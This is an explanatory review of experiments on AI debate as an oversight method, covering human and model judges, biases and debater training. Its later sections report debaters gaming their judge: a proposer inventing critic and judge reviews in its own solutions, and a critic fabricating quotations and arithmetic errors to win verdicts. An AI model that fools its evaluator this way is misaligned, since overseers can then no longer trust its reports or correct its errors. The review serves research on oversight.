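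The difference between debate and consultancy is less certain than the improvement itself. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, and the two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily be due to chance with so few people. Erroneous judges improved most, from 20% to 44%, but more than half still chose the false statement after reading the debate. Grounded judges rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own.

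Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction would carry over to a related question. Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic within the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since people asked about the debated claim itself had a similar result. But the score was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

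Human judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, as it was in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. In a larger pool that included people who later joined a panel, 61% of the verdicts after debate were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75, 74% were right.

### Language models judging the same debates

Language models knew far more about the subject at the start. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no belief to adopt, with p-values corrected for multiple tests.

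| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge that improved significantly, and Gemma was the only one that got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 17 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones in 190 verdicts, a decline that narrowly missed significance. Consultancy also reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

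Gemma's collapse had more to do with the order of the speeches than with their content. The researchers showed every debate in both orders. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when it came second. Llama's accuracy fell from 83% to 42% in the same way. Position bias apparently led these small judges to give up correct beliefs for whichever argument they read first. Gemma's stated confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 throughout, so it gave no warning of the errors.

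### Judges with an instilled belief

Since the models usually knew the answer, the researchers had to create judges that held a false belief. They mainly did this by stating a general belief in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and telling the model to answer from that perspective. On average, 87% of the models' specific answers before the debate matched the assigned belief. In the human experiments, general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time.

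| Judge | True belief, before → after | False belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had received. Its average accuracy across the groups given true and false beliefs barely changed (52.3% to 50.8%), so the average alone would not have shown this effect. The shifts in the two groups were small and not significant, but they were larger when the final question concerned a related subtopic. On those questions, accuracy rose from 89% to 96% with a true belief and fell from 15% to 6% with a false one, and both changes were significant before correction for multiple tests. Judges in the panel experiments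 shifted in the same directions when they read a debate alone, before any discussion.

GPT-5.2 showed the pattern more strongly. It was the only model that debate clearly helped when no belief was instilled, but with a false belief it lost two thirds of its few correct answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief, although Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the false statement about 80% of the time when it started with the false belief. Under these conditions, no judge with a false belief came close to choosing the true statement half the time.

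Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. It reduced accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% among those with a false one. The single advocate moved judges towards the side it argued for, whatever they believed. A debate gives the judge arguments for both sides, and the arguments for Claude's existing belief seem to have reinforced it.

The researchers also tried stronger methods on the three small models. One added a demographic profile to the prompt. Another, persona capping, altered the model's internal activations to keep them close to those of a character such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying. When both were combined with the stated belief, 79% of answers matched that belief, compared with 58% for persona capping alone. Debate did not significantly improve any small model under any method. Qwen did especially badly with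 a false belief. Under the combined method, its accuracy dropped from 31% to 4%, and it never switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

### Why debate helped people more than models

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less well when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judges could not have known what was in the hidden stories, so they had few beliefs to revise. Here the models either already knew the facts or were instructed to believe otherwise.

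Their other explanation is the gap in ability between debater and judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the Opus debaters to learn much from them, and the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. That would fit what Kenton and colleagues found when judge and debaters read the same material. But the researchers call this interpretation tentative, because they did not vary the gap independently and people differ from language models in many other ways.

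The instilled beliefs are also a doubtful substitute for real ones. The prompt told a judge to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. For the final verdict, the single judge saw its earlier answer again and was told to take it into account and not to rely on general knowledge. A model that kept to the false statement may have been following those instructions. The researchers acknowledge this conflict. The results are therefore better evidence of how a judge behaves when told to hold a belief than of how it would treat a falsehood it had learned in training.

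The study is also limited because no expert in the relevant fields checked the statements, which the authors wrote from reliable sources. Each question requires one piece of knowledge and little reasoning, so the results may not apply to claims that take several steps to check.

### Claims people already disagree about

Debate helped judges with opposing views in an experiment on COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks or vaccines did not work. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had judged true or false using journal articles, including one about whether pregnant women with the virus face a higher risk of severe illness. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, and the judges could question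 them.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about 7 points from debate. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the figure for sceptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Much of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy reduced mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. Among mainstream judges who started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing against it, only 39.5% kept that answer.

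This was an easier test of false belief than its subject suggests. Before the debate, the sceptics were right on 62% of the claims, almost as often as the mainstream judges (64%), so their distrust of masks or vaccines evidently did not determine most of their answers. The mistaken human judges in the debates about scientific discoveries started at 20% accuracy, so a much larger share of their answers needed correcting.

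The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment could also cite articles that the judges could not see, so debate brought in new evidence. But their sources included misinformation supporting the false claims, and the judges had to decide which sources to trust. The selection of judges may also have helped. Rahman and colleagues held the debate sessions after the consultancy sessions and invited back 51 of the 68 judges for their careful engagement and reasoning. Those judges had more practice and may have used the debates better than the full group would have.

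Debate was less likely to correct judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, it changed the minds of 62% of those with a confidence below 40, but only 33% of those with a confidence above 70. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident people, though the difference was not significant.

Language models judged the COVID-19 debates about as well as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.5% when it was given a human participant's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs and the debaters knew that profile. These are scores after the debate, so they don't show how much of the accuracy came from the debate and how much from what the models already knew.

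### Believing the model being judged

A judge's prior belief can also be about the debater. Someone who knows that a model is usually right has a reason to accept its next claim, even if that claim is a hallucination. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 freelancers who answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants gave an initial probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer with the warning that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual figure was 75%. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

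Neither group did better than it would have by always agreeing with GPT-4. Average accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

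Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Some of it could be reasonable inference, because a search that finds nothing against a usually reliable answer is weak evidence in its favour. But non-experts seldom knew where to look. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Both groups saw GPT-4's answer, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

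A good opponent might supply the missing objection, but the main experiment had no debate. In a smaller experiment that came closer to one, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about similar questions, and half of them also read one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only chatted with it 69%, and people who also read both arguments 73%. The arguments may have helped a little, but people would still have done better by always agreeing with the model. Neither side could rebut the other, and current models would probably argue both sides better.

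Always agreeing with the model is a harder baseline to beat than the usual consultancy, where the consultant is wrong half the time, but it would catch none of the model's remaining errors. Unlike someone checking a chatbot's answer, who usually knows what the model answered, the judge in most debate experiments doesn't know which answer the model would have given on its own, so it has little opportunity to defer to the model.

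### Preference for its own text

The author of a speech can influence the verdict too, if the judge favours text by itself or a closely related model. To measure self-preference, researchers have a judge compare its own answers with another model's and count how often it picks its own. That number alone proves little, because the judge's answers may really be better. One remedy is to have independent raters compare the same pairs:

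Self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer) − P(independent raters pick that answer)

If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and people pick them 60% of the time, the excess is 10 points.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared how often judge models and people preferred each model's answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered the data too limited to establish a bias, partly because the judges also favoured some other models. These judges are long out of date, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current ones. JudgeBiasBench tested newer models, but self-preference is not among the twelve biases it covers.

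Human raters are also an imperfect standard, since they have tastes of their own and can miss factual errors. For hallucination, it would be better to use questions with known answers and compare how often the judge accepts wrong ones:

P(accept | wrong, own family) − P(accept | wrong, other family)

If a judge accepts 40 of 100 wrong answers from its own model family and 30 of 100 equally hard-to-spot wrong answers from another, answer quality can't explain the 10-point difference. The judge may prefer familiar wording, or it may share the mistaken beliefs behind the answers. Having an unrelated model reword the answers would help distinguish these causes, because rewording should reduce the difference only to the extent that wording caused it.

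Most debate experiments provide little evidence about self-preference because they use the same model on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4 may have preferred Claude Opus 4.5's style, but Opus wrote both speeches in every debate, so a general preference for that style would not favour the false side. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o likewise judged two copies of itself, and it scored almost the same as Qwen, which judged an unrelated model. Self-preference becomes a problem when the debaters come from different model families, because a judge related to one of them could favour its speeches whichever side it defended.

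Using one family throughout removes that advantage, but related models may share false beliefs learned from overlapping training data. In their earlier study of moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. If this also applies to facts, a misconception shared across the family would make the debater on the false side more persuasive and the judge more inclined to agree. However, when GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model in that study, it rated those that went against that model's beliefs as higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance. Neither result shows how often a shared belief would lead a judge to accept a false claim.

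A shared error could do even more harm in a proposer-critic debate, because the critic may approve the proposer's mistake, as it sometimes did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. If the judge comes from the same family and shares the mistaken belief, no model in the debate has a reason to question the claim.

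## How a bias changes which side wins

A bias does the most harm when it regularly favours the false side. The harm also depends on how close the debate is.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and doesn't describe any real judge. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing the true side are t when no bias is at work. A bias of size b raises them if it favours the true side and lowers them if it favours the false side:

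log [ P(judge chooses true side) / P(judge chooses false side) ] = t + b or t − b

If t is 1.386, the odds that the judge picks the true side are 4 to 1, so it is right 80% of the time. A bias b of 0.7 toward the true side roughly doubles the odds to about 8 to 1, which raises accuracy to 89%. The same bias toward the false side roughly halves them to about 2 to 1, which lowers accuracy to 67%. If the bias falls on either side at random, accuracy averages about 78%, 2 points below that of an unbiased judge.

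In 100 debates like the one about TechCorp's invented $150 million, the unbiased judge would accept the invented figure in 20. A judge impressed by exact figures would accept it in about 33, because that bias always favors the debater defending the figure.

The same bias matters more in close debates than in clear ones:

| Accuracy without bias | Bias helps true side | Bias helps false side | Bias helps either side at random |
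|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% | 78% |
| 95% | 97% | 90% | 94% |

In the first row, average accuracy doesn't change when the bias favors a side at random, but the true side's chance of winning depends heavily on which side it favors. An experiment that reports only average accuracy would not show this.

Having the judge read each debate in both orders and averaging its log-odds removes a pure order bias. If the judge favours the first speaker, its log-odds are t + b when the true side goes first and t − b when it goes second. The average is t, which restores the 80% accuracy. A length bias doesn't cancel, because a speech's length doesn't depend on the order. If the false side's speech is longer, the log-odds are t − b in both orders, so averaging leaves accuracy at 67%. The same applies to a bias towards jargon, a confident tone or any other feature of the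 speech itself.

The cancellation also depends on the order shifting the log-odds by equal amounts in both readings, which a real judge may not do.

### Rhetorical devices in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* estimated something close to b in human judges. The researchers had language models write debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had thought guilty. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The culprit wears pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet, while the innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with pockets big enough to hide the necklace.

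The judges read the debate but not the story. Each side gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers made one plain debate per story, then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four devices, leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged. For each device, the model wrote two versions for the true side and two for the false side, so the four stories produced 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

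The study recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who read implausibly fast or failed a check on the story. Each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The table shows how far each device shifted verdicts towards the side that used it, with p-values before correction for multiple tests.

| Device | Change to the speech | Judges | Shift (points) | p |
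|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps measuring later evidence against one fact from the opening | 74 | +9.2 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | Relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 76 | +7.1 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 75 | +7.2 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | Adds a second supporting reason and more facts | 72 | +11.1 | 0.052 |
| All four together | | 297 | +8.6 | 0.002 |

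Across all devices combined, judges chose the manipulated side 58.6% of the time, 8.6 points more than the 50% expected if the devices had no effect (95% confidence interval for the shift: 2.9 to 14.2 points). No single device had a significant effect, but about 75 judges per device were too few to detect shifts of this size reliably. The study therefore supports the claim that these devices work as a group, but not that any one of them, such as jargon, works by itself.

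The verbosity result is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained another relevant reason. Some judges may have shifted toward the longer side because its case was stronger.

The researchers' statistical model has the same form as the illustration above:

log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = α + βX

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the judge picks side A or side B. X is +1 if side A used a device, −1 if side B did, and 0 in a plain debate. β was estimated at 0.366, so using a device multiplied a side's odds of being picked by about 1.44. If the effect carried over to the illustrative judge who is right 80% of the time, that judge would be right 85% of the time when the true side used the device and 73% of the time when the false side did.

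The effect did not show up in average accuracy, as the model predicts. Based on the published counts, judges were right in about 51% of the plain debates and 51% of the manipulated ones. A given bias b changes the most verdicts when judges are close to guessing, as they were here, so the shift might be smaller in debates with a clearer answer.

The plain debates fit the model less well. Judges chose side A in 71% of them, compared with 67% of the debates where A used a device and 50% of those where B did. Side A therefore did no better with a device than when neither side used one. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so chance could explain the high figure. The evidence for the shift comes from comparing the two groups of debates with a device, where the difference of 17 points is twice the reported shift.

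The same study found that judges favoured the first speaker, but the speaking order never changed within a story, so differences in difficulty between the stories may explain the result. The true side spoke first in the two stories that people judged most accurately (72% and 66%) and second in the other two (51% and 29%).

Few judges could tell which side was using a device. When asked after their verdict, 55% of those who read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the device may have helped them resist it, or they may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. These 88 judges were no better than the rest at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). The manipulated side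 was right half the time, so distrusting it was as likely to hurt as to help.

The judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy either. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, however, human judges were more accurate when they were more confident.

The debaters were told not to invent facts, so a program that checks quotations would probably have found little to flag in their speeches. Debaters who were also allowed to fabricate evidence would have had more ways to sway the judge.

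### Debates that had already moved a language model

The researchers screened the manipulated debates that the models wrote before using them. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged each manipulated debate and the plain version of the same story. A manipulated debate passed only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise, the researchers had it rewritten.

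This screening can't have created the human result, because it used no human verdicts. If people and language models respond to similar things, it probably made the effect larger than a first attempt at each device would have produced. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of devices already screened for effectiveness. That may be the more relevant figure for a debater trained to win, because training would also keep whatever worked on its judge.

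The screening is a bigger problem for any claim about language models as judges. In the 64 debates that passed, the six models changed 97 of the 192 verdicts that could have moved towards the manipulated side. The passing rule alone guaranteed 64 of those changes. A model's verdict can also change by chance, and because six models read each draft, one chance change could be enough for the draft to pass. To estimate how easily these devices sway the models, the researchers would also need the rejected drafts, or new models that had no part in the selection.

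### Stronger and weaker advocates in court

A debater can also have an advantage because it argues better in general. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with simulated legal contests. They used 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both parties in every case.

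Twenty judges then decided the cases, though some were the same model with more or less reasoning allowed. A judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. There were no rebuttals. The advocates' sides were random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy should give each advocate about half its contests. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half as

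p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, p₂ is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

Over 24,000 trials, every judge sided with the stronger advocate significantly more than half the time. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to over 90% of the time. If the judge would otherwise have been evenly split, those rates correspond to a b of about 0.5 to 2.3. A b above 1.386 would make the illustrative 80% judge choose the false side more often than the true one.

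That comparison goes further than the result supports, because Suttle and Lillis chose cases with no agreed right answer. On easier questions, a judge might recognise the right answer whoever argued for it. A stronger advocate may also win by raising a legal point that ought to influence the judge.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effect of legal content from that of presentation. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one side a summary of the professional lawyers' arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight tests, with win rates from 51% to 68%, though only one of these results was statistically significant on its own. Content evidently had some influence, but the summary usually made only a modest difference.

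Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models in effect did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although it was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the models. The models may have responded to features that lawyers don't value, but the graduates are a weak standard because they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance.

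A judge can resist a strong advocate and still judge poorly. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable judges on this measure, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It seems to have had trouble telling the arguments apart. In a separate test, judges decided each case without any arguments and then read one for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, did so 7% of the time. Gemini also had the lowest reversal rate when the order changed, at 11%, so its resistance to advocates was probably based on its assessment of the case.

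A single b can't describe the effect of reversing the order. In the published figures, only seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position, two the first and five the second. But judges with no overall preference also changed many verdicts when the order was reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning chose the first party 49.6% of the time but changed 27% of its verdicts. Order may have favoured the first party in some cases and the second in others. Averaging the log-odds over both orders would cancel such an effect within each case, whichever party it favoured.

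Some reversals will also be random changes that would have occurred without a swap. *Jagged Judges* (2026) checks for this by giving the judge an identical prompt ten times. The variation in those answers is a baseline for the effect of order. Suttle and Lillis ran a similar check using cases without arguments, and almost every judge was more stable there than when the order changed.

How real judges would compare is unknown, and Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?* that finding out would require experiments on judges themselves. The results also don't transfer directly to AI debates between two copies of one model, where neither side is the better advocate overall. One side can still have an advantage in a particular debate if the false answer is easier to argue for.

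### When persuasion overrides the truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) always had one agent explain the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms and another defend a false answer with confidence and emotion. Neither agent could reply to the other. The same model played both agents and the judge, which read the two answers in random order and picked one. Agarwal and Khanna repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten different word limits, from 30 to 300 words.

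Their basic measure, the persuasion override rate, is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. A second version gives more weight to confident mistakes:

CW-POR = Σᵢ 1[judge i-th verdict is wrong] · cᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the judge's confidence in its verdict on question i. It is the product of the judge's own rating, rescaled from a five-point scale, and the probability the model assigns to its preferred answer. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

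Suppose two judges are each wrong on three questions out of ten, so both have an override rate of 30%. If the first judge's confidence is 0.9 on each mistake and 0.6 on each correct verdict, its weighted rate is 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.2), or 39%. If the second judge's confidence is 0.4 when wrong and 0.8 when right, its weighted rate is 18%. Someone who reads the confidence ratings has a better chance of catching the second judge's mistakes.

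For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest at limits of about 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out information the judge needs, while long ones give emotional language more room to influence the judge. Both answers had the same word limit, so this doesn't test whether judges prefer the longer one.

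The override rate is the judge's error rate under these conditions, so despite its name it doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion. In the illustrative model, a judge with t = 1.386 and a bias of 0.7 towards forceful speeches would be wrong about 33% of the time here. So would a judge without that bias whose t was 0.686, perhaps because it already believed some of the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA collects. Telling the two judges apart would require also testing the forceful style on the true side, as the detective debates did with their devices.

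Some evidence suggests that forceful language isn't necessary to mislead a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested explanations written with 41 techniques on judges that handle both images and text. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, such as flattery, urgency or appeals to authority. Their ratings agreed closely on which techniques used more of it, but no model's ratings predicted how badly a technique misled the judges (all correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04).

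## What happens when debaters are trained to win over the judge

Training can amplify the effect of a small judge bias, because the judge's verdict is the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. If the judge gives higher scores for a confident tone as well as for correctness, training reinforces both. Judge hacking means winning verdicts through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

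Suppose a debater sounds confident in 5% of its speeches, and the judge gives those speeches an average reward 0.1 higher than the rest. Before training, the bias adds only 0.005 to the debater's average reward. In a simple model of training, each update changes the odds that the debater uses this tone:

new odds = old odds × e^(ηΔ)

Δ is the difference in reward, and η sets the size of the update. With Δ = 0.1 and η = 2, each update multiplies the odds that the debater sounds confident by 1.22. It sounds confident in 28% of its speeches after 10 updates, 74% after 20 and 96% after 30. By then the debater benefits from the judge's bias in almost every speech, even though the bias has not grown.

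Real judges can be swayed this much. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 62% of the judges who explained their verdicts on a manipulated debate had chosen the manipulated side. An opponent might counteract this by exposing the trick, since it gains whenever the other side loses. But the opponent is trained on the same verdicts, so it can also learn to exploit the judge.

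### A proposer with and without a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which of these effects is stronger. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they left unchanged throughout training.

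The tasks were mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Half the problems were for training and half for testing. The main runs used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the comparison condition, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate condition, a critic commented on the solution before the judge ruled. The same model played proposer and critic, and could reason privately before writing in either role. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic lost reward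 for exceeding a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Another run rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer, as an approximate ceiling on performance.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% | Holds |
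| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Levels off |

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, that correlation stayed stable for much longer.

Debate's higher peak closed about 45% of the gap to the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that this peak is higher than the one without a critic, but they concede that the figure is too high because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. They care more about what happens after the peak, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

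The critic may not fully explain the delay in judge hacking. For stability, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly would probably take longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

### Impersonating the judge

The proposer trained without a critic learned to write comments in the names of other participants. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% it did so in nearly all of them. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

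In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? The proposer counted the sets of letters from 1 to 7 that might remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. It assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. Each set of k remaining letters from the first seven therefore allows k + 2 orders, and adding these up over all the sets gives 704.

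The solution then included invented reviews in which a critic and a judge both found the logic sound. The real judge repeated the argument, mistakenly put letter 9 last instead of first, and accepted the answer.

The judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the proposer might cite non-existent results as facts. These instructions alone evidently gave little protection against a proposer that had been rewarded in training for getting past them.

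Such tricks also seem to transfer easily to new problems. When the reward was based on true answers, it was much higher on the training problems than on the test problems. This gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge, and the contrast was sharper when training used only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors across many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. The proposer could therefore learn a trick from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and use it successfully on many others.

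Two remedies that did not use a critic failed. The proposer exploited the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### What the critic learned

When it faced a critic, the proposer stopped impersonating people, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and told that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. In others, it was instructed to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Training produced the same behaviour with both prompts, because a critic gets no reward for agreeing with a solution that the judge then accepts.

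In the model by Chen and colleagues, a critic that objects to everything conveys no information by objecting, so the judge has to test what the critic says. In the main runs, the judge often did. In one debate, the proposer assumed that a quantity could reach its lower limit of about 3.62. The critic replied that the relevant equation then has only one real root, although the problem requires three positive ones. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, and the judge checked the derivation and rejected the objection.

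This balance depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. That limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error.

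Part of the critic's difficulty was persuading the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict.

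### Quotations that the judge could have checked

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the judge was easily swayed and the critic behaved much worse, relying mainly on bluffing. The critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, adding bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes.

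Here the judge failed to detect hallucinations in the debate itself. It had the problem and the whole solution, so it could have seen that the quoted words were missing without a hidden source or special knowledge. In the TechCorp example, the equivalent would be a critic claiming that the summary gives revenue of $2.5 billion, and a judge believing this even though the actual figure of $2.1 billion is on the same page.

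A judge that believes the critic's invented evidence will reject a correct solution. If the solution is wrong for some other reason, the judge reaches the right verdict on false grounds. The critic is rewarded for inventing evidence in both cases.

A quote checker like the one Khan and colleagues used could catch the invented quotations, but not a false claim that the proposer had misread the problem.

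Training against the weakened judge in effect rewarded the critic for bluffing. A critic that hasn't been trained against a judge can also make a false objection by mistake, but it isn't rewarded for doing so.

Training removed some dishonesty. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give wrong answers. The proposers obeyed at first, and one revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After about 20% of training, they had learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. However, a critic told to mislead the weakened judge continued to convince it with invented arithmetic errors.

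### What a rebuttal changed

Kenton and colleagues then let the proposer answer the critic before the weakened judge ruled. In a rebuttal, the proposer can say that it never wrote the words attributed to it. The judge's verdicts stayed closest to the truth when the debate included a rebuttal, less close when it included only a critique, and least close when the judge heard the proposer alone. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's accuracy on test problems nearly matched the stronger judge's accuracy in the debate without one.

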